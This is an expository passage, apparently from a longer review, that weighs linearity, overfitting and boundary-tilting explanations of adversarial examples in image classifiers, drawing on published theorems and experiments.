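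The objection about visible attacks is the weakest of Tanay and Griffin's points. They compared a linear model on digits with a deep network on photographs, so the model and the images both differed. Szegedy's group had attacked linear and nonlinear models on the same digits and needed changes of about the same size. The difference in visibility between the attacks on the digits and the panda may therefore be due more to the images than to the models.

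### Horses in the noise

On KDnuggets, Goodfellow replied to the pockets hypothesis by claiming that networks mislabel most arbitrary points, which is more than the derivation supports. As evidence, he cited the network that confidently classified about 70% of noise images as horses.

The 2014 paper describes similar experiments in more detail. Several classifiers received noise as input, and any class probability above 50% counted as a mistake. On noise images the size of MNIST digits, a maxout network made mistakes 98.35% of the time, a linear softmax classifier made them 59.8% of the time, and a radial-basis network made none. A CIFAR-10 network made mistakes on 93.4% of noise images. Almost half of its mistakes were "frog" and none were "horse", so the preference for horses was specific to one network.

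Linearity helps explain why networks misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the decision boundary, so the model's confidence rises even as the input gets further from the training data. In a radial-basis network, confidence falls as that distance grows.

But these noise images are extremely far from any photograph or digit. The MNIST-sized ones typically lie at a Euclidean distance of 28 or more from any digit, about ten times the distance between the closest 4 and 9. A network's behavior on them therefore reveals little about its behavior on images that differ only slightly from a real one. When Szegedy's group added much weaker noise, typically 0.3 per pixel, to MNIST digits, their two networks with hidden layers misread only 5% and 4.3% of them.

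Goodfellow's group also found that training could remove the errors on noise. One maxout network learned to reject every noise image without losing accuracy on digits, but a single gradient step starting from noise still produced images that it accepted as digits. Errors on noise are therefore much less relevant as evidence against the pockets hypothesis than the connected regions of error that researchers have found close to real images.

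### How linear networks are near real images

If the loss were linear for all perturbations within the budget, one gradient step would find the worst one and further steps would add nothing. Ordinary networks don't behave this way. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. The network still labelled 38.0% of the images correctly after one gradient step, but only 0.2% after 20 smaller steps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites the advantage of multi-step attacks as a reason to doubt the linear account.

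One-step and multi-step attacks also change an image in different directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, compared the two kinds of perturbation for an ordinary ImageNet network. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.13. Two random directions in a space that large would give a value much closer to zero, so the first gradient carries useful information, but the more effective multi-step attack soon moves in a different direction.

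In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested how far the linear approximation holds by changing images by increasing amounts and comparing the responses of seven trained image networks with those the gradient predicted. Along random directions, the actual and predicted responses typically differed by more than 10% once the average pixel change reached between 0.05 and 0.31 of a brightness level. Along the direction to which a network was most sensitive, the approximation failed at even smaller changes. Adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 usually allow changes of up to eight brightness levels, and the change to the panda image was about one.

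The gradient still reliably predicts whether a small step will raise or lower the model's score. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ODIN, a method that detects unfamiliar images by taking a gradient-sign step of about a third of a brightness level. The score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically only 31% to 64% as far as predicted. They also tested DeepFool, an attack that jumps to where the decision boundary would be if the network were linear. On a linear network, the first jump would always change the label, but it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. DeepFool usually needed only a few more jumps. The fast gradient sign method can therefore work on a network that is only roughly linear, so its success is poor evidence that networks are more linear than that.

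Robust networks are a bigger problem for the claim that networks are too linear. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave their network some extra training on adversarial examples, its loss curved much less around the test images. After that, its accuracy was similar under one-step and 20-step attacks, at 61.0% and 56.9%. They also explained why curvature can help an attacker. Suppose the loss starts with a slope of 1 and has to rise by 1 to change the label. The attacker has to move the input a distance of 1 if the slope stays constant, but only half that distance if the slope increases by 4 for each unit of distance.

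To test whether lower curvature caused robustness or was a side effect of it, they trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, one such network kept 36.3% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 43.7% for an adversarially trained one. Making the loss more linear therefore produced most of the benefit of adversarial training.

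Making a network less linear can make it look safer than it is. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network against one-step attacks. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy against these attacks suddenly rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy against multi-step attacks fell from 40.1% to zero. The gradients at an image and at a random point nearby had been almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.95, but after the change the cosine was 0.05. The network had become so curved that a single gradient no longer led to its errors, though multi-step attacks still found them. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same kind of curvature on ImageNet three years earlier.

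The 2026 paper *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* nevertheless measures how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses to a one-step attack. This measure is unreliable. A network can do well against the attack because it is strongly curved, like Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, or because its loss is nearly flat, as in a robust network.

### Steepness and the question of cause

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, give an inequality that separates linearity from steepness. For any perturbation δ within the budget,

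|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ

The first term on the right is the change predicted from the slope, the quantity in Goodfellow's argument. The second, γ, is the largest error of the linear prediction anywhere within the budget. A network is safe if both are small, so a perfectly linear loss is harmless as long as it is nearly flat. Qin and colleagues trained networks to keep both terms small and reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet under strong attacks with a budget of 4/255, a record at the time.

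Flatness also explains why calling robust networks "more linear" is slightly misleading. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured networks adversarially trained against increasingly large perturbations. As the training perturbations grew, the response predicted from the gradient for a random perturbation shrank about 40-fold, but the distance over which the prediction held stayed almost the same. The networks had become much less sensitive, and curvature can shrink in absolute terms along with the slope. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) likewise connects robustness with regions around the training data where the network's output is nearly constant.

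Goodfellow and colleagues had described this kind of solution in 2014. They observed that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can be constant near each training image and change in between, so that different images still get different labels. Their call for more nonlinear models makes sense if it refers to the function as a whole, and the later findings in favour of linearity concern only the small area around each image.

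Their paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. It claims that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, which is true if the sum of the absolute weights is large compared with the clean score. It also claims that linearity is the "primary cause" of neural networks' vulnerability, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Networks depart from linearity well within the usual limits on perturbation size, and the strongest attacks exploit the curvature. Decision trees also have adversarial examples, although their output changes in jumps and has no slope for an attacker to follow.

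Linearity still explains how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a confident mistake, but it doesn't explain why the network has the weights that allow this. The half-noise images show that training sometimes finds weights that are perfectly safe. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that ordinary training doesn't require resistance to small changes, but that doesn't explain why it so often produces weights that make a network vulnerable.

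## The view that networks overfit

Overfitting would explain where the harmful weights come from. A network has enough weights to fit the peculiarities of its training images as well as the patterns that matter, and an attacker might exploit those peculiarities. But researchers have used "overfitting" for three different claims: that a network fits chance features of its training sample, that it memorises wrong labels, and that it has too few examples to learn a robust rule.

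### Accidents of the sample

An overfitted network normally does well on its training data and badly on new data, but networks with adversarial examples usually do well on both. Overfitting also makes it hard to explain why different networks share errors. Two networks trained on different images should fit different accidental patterns, yet Szegedy's group found that a perturbation made for one often fools the other. Goodfellow and colleagues added that models tend to give the same wrong answer. When a deep maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

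Goodfellow and his colleagues found that the standard remedies for overfitting did little against adversarial examples. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged the answers, which should cancel the quirks of each network. The combined networks still misread 91.1% of digits when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. All twelve had the same training digits, so averaging could not have removed the effects of chance patterns in the sample itself. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, either stopped the network from learning its training digits or brought no benefit. Training with random noise barely helped, and a model that also learned what digits look like in general misread 97.5% of adversarial digits. Goodfellow's article for KDnuggets reports that averaging over several glimpses of the same image also failed.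 Tanay and Griffin later had more success with a strong weight penalty on a linear classifier.

Some adversarial examples depend on chance. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained from different starting points. They then applied the small random crops, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. This restored the original label for about 86% of these images, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial images. But the networks shared a training set, so these errors reflect chance in the training run more than chance in which training examples were sampled.

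### Memorised wrong labels

Practitioners often train a network until it gives every training image the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. This is called interpolation. It often does surprisingly little harm to accuracy on new images, and theorists call such cases "benign overfitting". Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) argued in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that interpolation makes adversarial examples inevitable.

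The nearest-neighbour classifier shows how. Suppose 1% of the training labels are wrong at random, and a test point lies well inside its own class. The classifier mislabels the point only if its closest neighbour has a wrong label, which happens 1% of the time. An attacker, however, can move the point to any training point within the budget. If there are 300 of these, the chance that at least one has a wrong label is

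1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With 30 points within reach, the chance is 26%.

Belkin and colleagues proved a general version for interpolating classifiers, which fit every training label, when their ordinary accuracy approaches the best possible as the data grow. Each wrong label creates a small "basin" of errors around it. The basins eventually take up almost none of the input space, but if every part of the space has some label noise, there is a basin arbitrarily close to every point. The basins resemble the pockets that Szegedy's group had imagined, and the proof gives a reason why training would create them, which Tanay and Griffin had found missing.

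Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, worked out how many examples this takes. Suppose k balls of radius ρ cover the data, and each ball contains an equal share of the data and only one class. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, then with probability 1 − q every interpolating classifier is vulnerable everywhere to perturbations of size 2ρ, provided the number of training examples n satisfies

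n ≥ (k/η) · ln(k/q)

With that many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one, which is within 2ρ of every point in the ball. For 1,000 balls, 1% wrong labels and 95% certainty, n is about 990,000.

They also tested the idea on networks, using one picture of a 0 and one of a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the two pictures, and flipped some of the labels. With enough noise, the network could memorise the flipped labels. Over a range of flip rates, its ordinary test error stayed near zero while its error under attack jumped. In the network's last internal layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

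Adversarial training reduces memorisation, though less than Sanyal and colleagues suggest. They gave random labels to 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits (15%). An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, 994 of them random. It therefore still fitted almost nine-tenths of the random labels.

Later theory has confirmed that benign overfitting can be harmful under attack. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied linear models with more weights than examples. They took the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit noisy data exactly, and proved that whenever it overfits benignly, it is vulnerable to attack, even if the true relationship is robust. According to *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), its error under attack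 can grow without limit.

The training method matters, however. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that, if the perturbations are moderate, adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit and still come close to the best possible accuracy, with or without an attack. It is also unclear how much of this theory applies to real image collections. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that nearly all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes far more dimensions than data points. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images but 3,072 dimensions.

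### Label noise in clean datasets

Even standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues picked out examples from both, and found that ordinary networks had learned all of these wrong labels while adversarially trained networks had learned none. But they concluded that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised errors can explain, and that removing the wrong labels would not make the networks robust.

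One reason is that the nearest-neighbour example assumes 300 training points within the attacker's reach. There are usually none, because two different photographs of frogs almost always differ by far more than 8/255 at some pixel. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extended the earlier theorem to any distribution of data in a bounded region. They roughly estimated that, for MNIST with a budget of 0.2, the guarantee would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. They also proved that the guarantee cannot be made much better without further assumptions. When data points are far apart, a classifier can fit each wrong label inside a tiny region and remain robust almost everywhere else.

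Yet in experiments with only 50,000 MNIST images, deliberately corrupting labels made networks much more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Paleka and Sanyal therefore suspect that the regions of error around mislabelled points are more than tiny holes. In their illustration, the data lie along a line, and the region of error is narrow on the line but spreads out above it, like a T, so a small step off the line takes many correctly labelled points into it. On this account, the damage depends as much on how the network fits wrong labels as on the labels themselves.

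They also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes by training networks on CIFAR-10 with labels chosen by majority vote among three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong. The networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, but random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. This is probably because people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them.

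This is strong evidence against label noise as the main cause in the standard datasets. If raising the error rate to 9% makes little difference, removing the few errors in the original labels is unlikely to matter much. Label noise may matter more in datasets with many random errors, or with errors planted by an attacker.

### Too few examples to learn a robust rule

A network might also be vulnerable because its training set, though correctly labelled, is too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this can happen in a very simple problem. Each input consists of d numbers, and the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres, θ and −θ:

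x = yθ + noise, where y is 1 or −1

The numbers in θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise follows a bell curve whose spread can grow in proportion to d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to train a linear classifier to 99% accuracy. If the classifier must also withstand changes of up to ε in each input number, where ε is a small constant, a constant multiple of ε²√d examples is enough. Every learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples to achieve this robustness.

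The difference comes from noise in the learned weights. For example, the data might have 10,000 dimensions, class centres made of 1s and −1s, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses its one training example as its weights gives a new input from the positive class a score of about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so it is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 41,000, so an attacker can cancel a typical score by changing each number in the input by about 0.25. Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in each weight to 0.5 and the sum to about 10,000, so the attacker has to change each number by about 1.

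This weakens the argument that high test accuracy rules out overfitting, since the one-example classifier is accurate on new data but vulnerable because of the noise in its sample. It doesn't fully support the overfitting explanation, though. The 0.25 perturbation aimed at this classifier would typically lower the score of a classifier built from a different example by only about 4%. Real perturbations transfer much better between networks trained on different images.

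The need for extra data also depends on the problem. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every input number is either 1 or −1. A classifier can first round each number to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, a fixed rounding step gave close to the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

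On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network learned to resist attacks on its training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy under attack on test images. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between training and test robustness as a persistent challenge.

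A shortage of data therefore helps explain why adversarial training falls short, but not why ordinary networks can be fooled by small changes to images they were trained on, as Szegedy's group found on MNIST. More data would not necessarily fix this, because ordinary training does not require robustness.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks do overfit in the textbook sense. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy throughout training and found that it rose on the training images while it fell on the test images, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

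The simplest remedy is to stop early, when robust accuracy on a separate set of images is highest. With early stopping, the basic method of Mądry and colleagues performed as well as later methods that had claimed large improvements. Rice and colleagues also tried other standard remedies on a smaller CIFAR-10 network:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
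| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Blanking out part of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Blending pairs of images and their labels | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by another network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone, and they had to be combined with early stopping because accuracy fluctuated widely late in training. This fits the claim that robust learning needs more data.

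The cause of robust overfitting is still unsettled. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is much milder at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger ones, and lists label noise as one proposed explanation. Adversarial training may create some of that noise, since it keeps an image's original label even if a large perturbation has made the image ambiguous. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a "central failure mode" of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly relieve.

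### Why a bigger model need not be more fragile

If overfitting made networks fragile, smaller networks might seem safer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that points the other way. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of distance in the input. To fit n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise allows for, a model with p adjustable weights needs

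L ≳ √(nd/p)

where the sign leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Merely fitting the data takes about n weights, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd. For data the size of MNIST, with 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, a model with 60,000 weights would have an L of at least about 28. It would take 47 million weights to bring that minimum down to 1.

The proof uses the fact that, under many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that any one such function matches n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

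Bubeck and Sellke speculated about how many weights a network needs to be robust on real data, using a smaller "effective" dimension in place of the number of pixels. For MNIST, they estimated one to ten million weights. In earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion weights, at least ten times the size of the robust networks of the time. Both estimates depend heavily on the guessed dimension.

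Later papers have extended the law and shown its limits. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers that also requires about nd weights, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers data with more extreme values. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes a limit on the size of the weights for common two-layer networks, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks can violate the law if their weights can be arbitrarily large. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only the weaker bound √(n/p), so about n weights may sometimes be enough.

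The law gives a minimum for L, so a large network can be smooth but does not have to be. Fitting noise can also do harm even when the function is smooth. More and colleagues prove that a smooth function can fit noisy labels and keep its error low on perturbed training inputs, while its error on new inputs stays at least as high as the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law's minimum need not hold if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise, and they cite the success of early stopping as support. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks generally reached higher robust accuracy, but networks of every width lost some of it when training went on too long.

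## The view that training leaves the boundary too close to the data

A network can label new images accurately and still be fragile if its decision boundary lies close to them in a direction along which natural images hardly ever differ. Test accuracy does not reveal this weakness, because ordinary test images never differ enough in that direction to cross the boundary, but an attacker can change an image in any direction.

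### Directions that images hardly use

Most directions in the space of images are of this kind, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and so don't vary independently. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) ranked directions by how much the images vary along them. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variation, and on MNIST 153 of 784 do. The images of a single class vary even less. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates that a CIFAR-10 class has about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. Natural inputs therefore lie near a thin region, which researchers call the data manifold.

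A two-dimensional example shows how a boundary can exploit this. Suppose one class is centred at +1 on the first axis and the other at −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. On the second axis, both are centred at 0 and have a standard deviation of only 0.001. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses the first coordinate alone, and its boundary lies at a distance of 1 from each centre. Now change the weights to (1, 50):

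score = x₁ + 50x₂

The second coordinate typically adds or subtracts only 0.05, which rarely matters when scores are near 1 or −1. The new classifier mislabels about 4 points in 100,000, compared with 3 for the old one. But the distance from each centre to the boundary has shrunk to

1 ÷ √(1² + 50²) ≈ 0.02

An attacker can therefore change the label of a point at (1, 0) by moving it just past (1, −0.02). The move is tiny compared with the distance between the classes, but it is 20 times the usual variation on the second axis, so the new point resembles neither class.

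Random noise would often cross such a boundary in two dimensions, but rarely in 3,072, where most random changes run almost parallel to it.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed this picture in place of the linear explanation and worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers. They compared each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary runs halfway between the two averages. The angle δ between the two classifiers' weights shows how far the other boundary has tilted. If that boundary also passes through the midpoint, and the averages are a distance D apart, then each average lies at a distance of

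(D/2) · cos δ

from it. In the example above, D is 2 and δ is about 88.9°, which gives 0.02 again.

Tilting the boundary in a direction where the data vary little reduces accuracy only slightly. Tanay and Griffin calculated a case in which the variance was 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the classifier's labels for only 0.2% of the points. With no variation in the second direction, no labels would change. Almost any linear classifier therefore has a counterpart that is about as accurate but far more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

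Tanay and Griffin tested whether training produces such boundaries by training support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, with seven strengths of regularisation (here, a penalty on large weights). The strongest penalty gave an angle of about 4° and weights that looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the weakest gave an angle of 83° and weights that looked like noise. The machines with weak penalties made almost no errors on the training digits, but they made more errors on new digits than the machines with a moderate penalty did. The perturbations that fooled them were small and noisy, like the one that made GoogLeNet misclassify the panda.

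Tanay and Griffin found the same effect in their half-noise images after replacing 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can label better than chance. With regularisation, the machine did not fit the pure-noise images, and its boundary tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, it fitted all of them by tilting its boundary 87°. This is ordinary overfitting, and they suspected that deep networks do something similar.

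However, their remedy was much less effective when they rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance. Even with the penalty that gave the best accuracy, the angle rose to about 90°. Rescaling magnifies the directions with little variation, so a small weight on the rescaled data is equivalent to a very large weight on the original pixels. The machine misclassified only 1.5% of clean digits, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer. Deep networks transform their inputs many times, which may be why weight decay helped so little with the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues.

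### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the idea to deep networks. They picture natural images as lying on a flat sheet in the middle of a room, with images of cats and guacamole scattered across it. A boundary could stand upright like a wall and wind between the two groups. Shamir and colleagues argue that training instead lays the boundary almost flat against the sheet, then bends it into shallow dimples so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. Every image is then a very short vertical distance from the boundary.

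They expect this because training pushes the boundary only where it mislabels an image. If the boundary starts well above the sheet, those pushes are downward, so nearly every one brings it closer to the sheet. A network whose score changes steeply in the vertical direction also needs only shallow dimples, which are easier to learn than a winding wall.

In this model, perturbations are small and look like noise because they point away from the sheet, not toward images of the other class. On this view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The model also offers an explanation of why networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples can recognise ordinary images. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance ε below a cat image. The attack moves the image down by 2ε, and the result is labelled guacamole. A second network trained on this image has to place its boundary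 above it. If it leaves a gap of ε, its boundary ends up where the first one was, and the original cat is on the correct side. This explanation assumes that both networks form dimples of similar depth. Shamir and colleagues list transfer between different networks as the main problem they have not solved.

In plots of small artificial problems, the boundary first approached the data and then formed dimples, as the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly at the start of training and then fluctuated, although it was already small before training.

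For real images, the group estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They measured how much of each perturbation lay along the manifold, and how much further an attack had to move an image when confined to it.

| Images | Dimensions of the estimated manifold | Perturbation's length ÷ length of its part along the manifold | Same ratio for a random direction | Distance needed along the manifold ÷ distance without restriction |
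|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Attacks restricted to moving off the manifold needed only 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted ones. This is weaker support for the model than it appears, because almost any direction in such a large space is nearly perpendicular to such a thin manifold. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations avoided the manifold more than random directions would. The values in the last column are also close to what a locally linear network would give, so they add little independent evidence. A classifier unaffected by changes that natural images rarely contain would have a ratio of 1, so the measurements do show that networks are very sensitive to these changes, but they don't show that training makes networks especially sensitive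 in those directions.

Adversarial training seems to reduce this sensitivity. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) estimated an image's distance from the manifold by how much it changed when a generative network reconstructed it. Images that fooled adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than images that fooled ordinary ones, and training with larger perturbations brought them closer still. They conjecture that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt. They saw this in a two-dimensional test but did not measure the tilt in networks trained on images.

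### Weights that training never changes

Some of the sensitivity may be left over from the start of training. Each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values. The same is true of the weights along any direction in which the training data have no component.

Melamed and colleagues used this to prove that a two-layer ReLU network is sensitive in unused directions. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that only the first layer learns. Suppose ℓ of the d input dimensions are unused, and k of the m hidden units are active for a given image. With high probability, the part of the score's gradient that lies in the unused directions has a length of at least

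√(kℓ ÷ 2md)

If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused, this comes to about 0.47, however large the image is. Training nearly stops once the scores are moderately large, so a moderate step can be enough to cancel a score. Meanwhile, the typical length of an image grows as √d. To prove that the label flips, Melamed and colleagues also had to assume many more unused dimensions than hidden units. In that case, the same direction works for every image, and only the sign and size of the step differ.

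Two simple remedies are smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights. The penalty shrinks unused weights at every step, and nothing in the data pushes them back up. If they shrank by 0.01% per step, they would be below 1% of their starting size after 50,000 steps. Real photographs don't fully fit the theorem's assumptions, because they vary at least slightly in most directions.

### A preference for small weights

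Other theorems predict fragility whatever the starting weights, as long as training succeeds in fitting the data. They rely on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well. For two-layer ReLU networks, earlier work had shown what happens if training continues after every example has the right label. With very small steps and a standard loss, the weights approach a solution of this problem:

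minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ stands for all the weights, N(x) is the network's score and the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. Training thus favours small weights that still give each example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Strictly, it approaches a point that meets the standard conditions for a solution but may not have the smallest possible weights. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve these scores also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that in a neural network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the data.

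Their simplest example works in any even number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, it has 10,000 training points, each on its own axis at a distance of 100 from the origin, and half of them have each label. A robust network can use one hidden unit per point, with a threshold that keeps the unit at zero until an input is halfway to the point. An attacker has to move a point by 50 to change its label. A second network drops the thresholds and halves the weights. It gives every point the same score as before, so the preference for small weights favours it. But each point is now where every other unit starts to activate. By slightly activating the 5,000 units of the opposite label, an attacker can turn a score of 1 into −1 with a perturbation of length 2.8.

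Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer networks of any width. The proof assumes that both labels are common and that the training points are nearly orthogonal. With m training points in d dimensions, every network that training can approach is vulnerable to a perturbation of length about √(d/m), even though a robust network would withstand one of length proportional to √d. The same perturbation, with its sign flipped where needed, works on every training point and every such network, which matches the universal and transferable perturbations seen in practice.

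The theorem applies only when there are fewer training points than input dimensions, and it covers only the training points. In experiments with up to d^1.5 training points in d dimensions, or about 32,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, one small perturbation still flipped the predicted labels of at least 92% of them. Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the training labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them.

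Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed that limitation. Their data have d dimensions and form k clusters, each with a single label, and k must be small compared with d. The cluster centres lie at a distance of √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions. Given enough examples to cover every cluster, the trained network labels almost all new points correctly, but a perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) can change the label it gives to almost any of them. A network with one hidden unit per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand perturbations of up to √d/8.

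The difference comes from the number of directions that affect the score. Near a given point, the robust network's score depends on the direction of one cluster, while the trained network's score depends on the directions of all k. An attacker can therefore combine small changes in many directions to fool the trained network, much as in Goodfellow's argument about pixels. With 100 times as many clusters, the perturbation in the theorem is about one-tenth as long.

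### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

The trained network in the theorem of Frei and colleagues does not overfit. Its training data has no wrong labels, and the network performs well on new data. The harmful perturbation is a combination of the true cluster centres, so training on a different sample would not change it. More examples would not remove the vulnerability either, since the theorem also covers training sets far larger than the network needs.

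A larger network does not solve the problem. Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that some data can be fitted smoothly only by a network with many weights, but Frei and colleagues show that training can still produce a fragile solution when the network is large enough for a robust one. Memorisation does not explain the fragility in their setting, because a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every example, is robust there when the clusters are tight. Overfitting, Tanay and Griffin's explanation, fits their unregularised support vector machines, but a boundary can be too close to the data without overfitting.

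### When training does find a robust boundary

These results depend on the details of the network. Hancheng Min and René Vidal proved in 2025 that if the hidden units use a polynomial version of ReLU, idealised training with infinitesimal steps finds a classifier that withstands perturbations of a fixed size. Their proof, cited in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), applies to Gaussian mixtures, which are clusters whose points follow a bell curve around each centre.

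Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how long ordinary training takes to reach a robust solution when it does converge to one. They studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1, for which the best boundary is at 0. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of training steps, t, so the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks as 1/ln(t). In about 10% of successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of 0 would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

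Getting within 0.1, however, would take a few hundred thousand steps at most in a typical run of this kind. Slow convergence can make a network somewhat less robust, but in this example it does not leave the boundary 50 times too close to the data. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge no faster, though their proof covers only the small network.

### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

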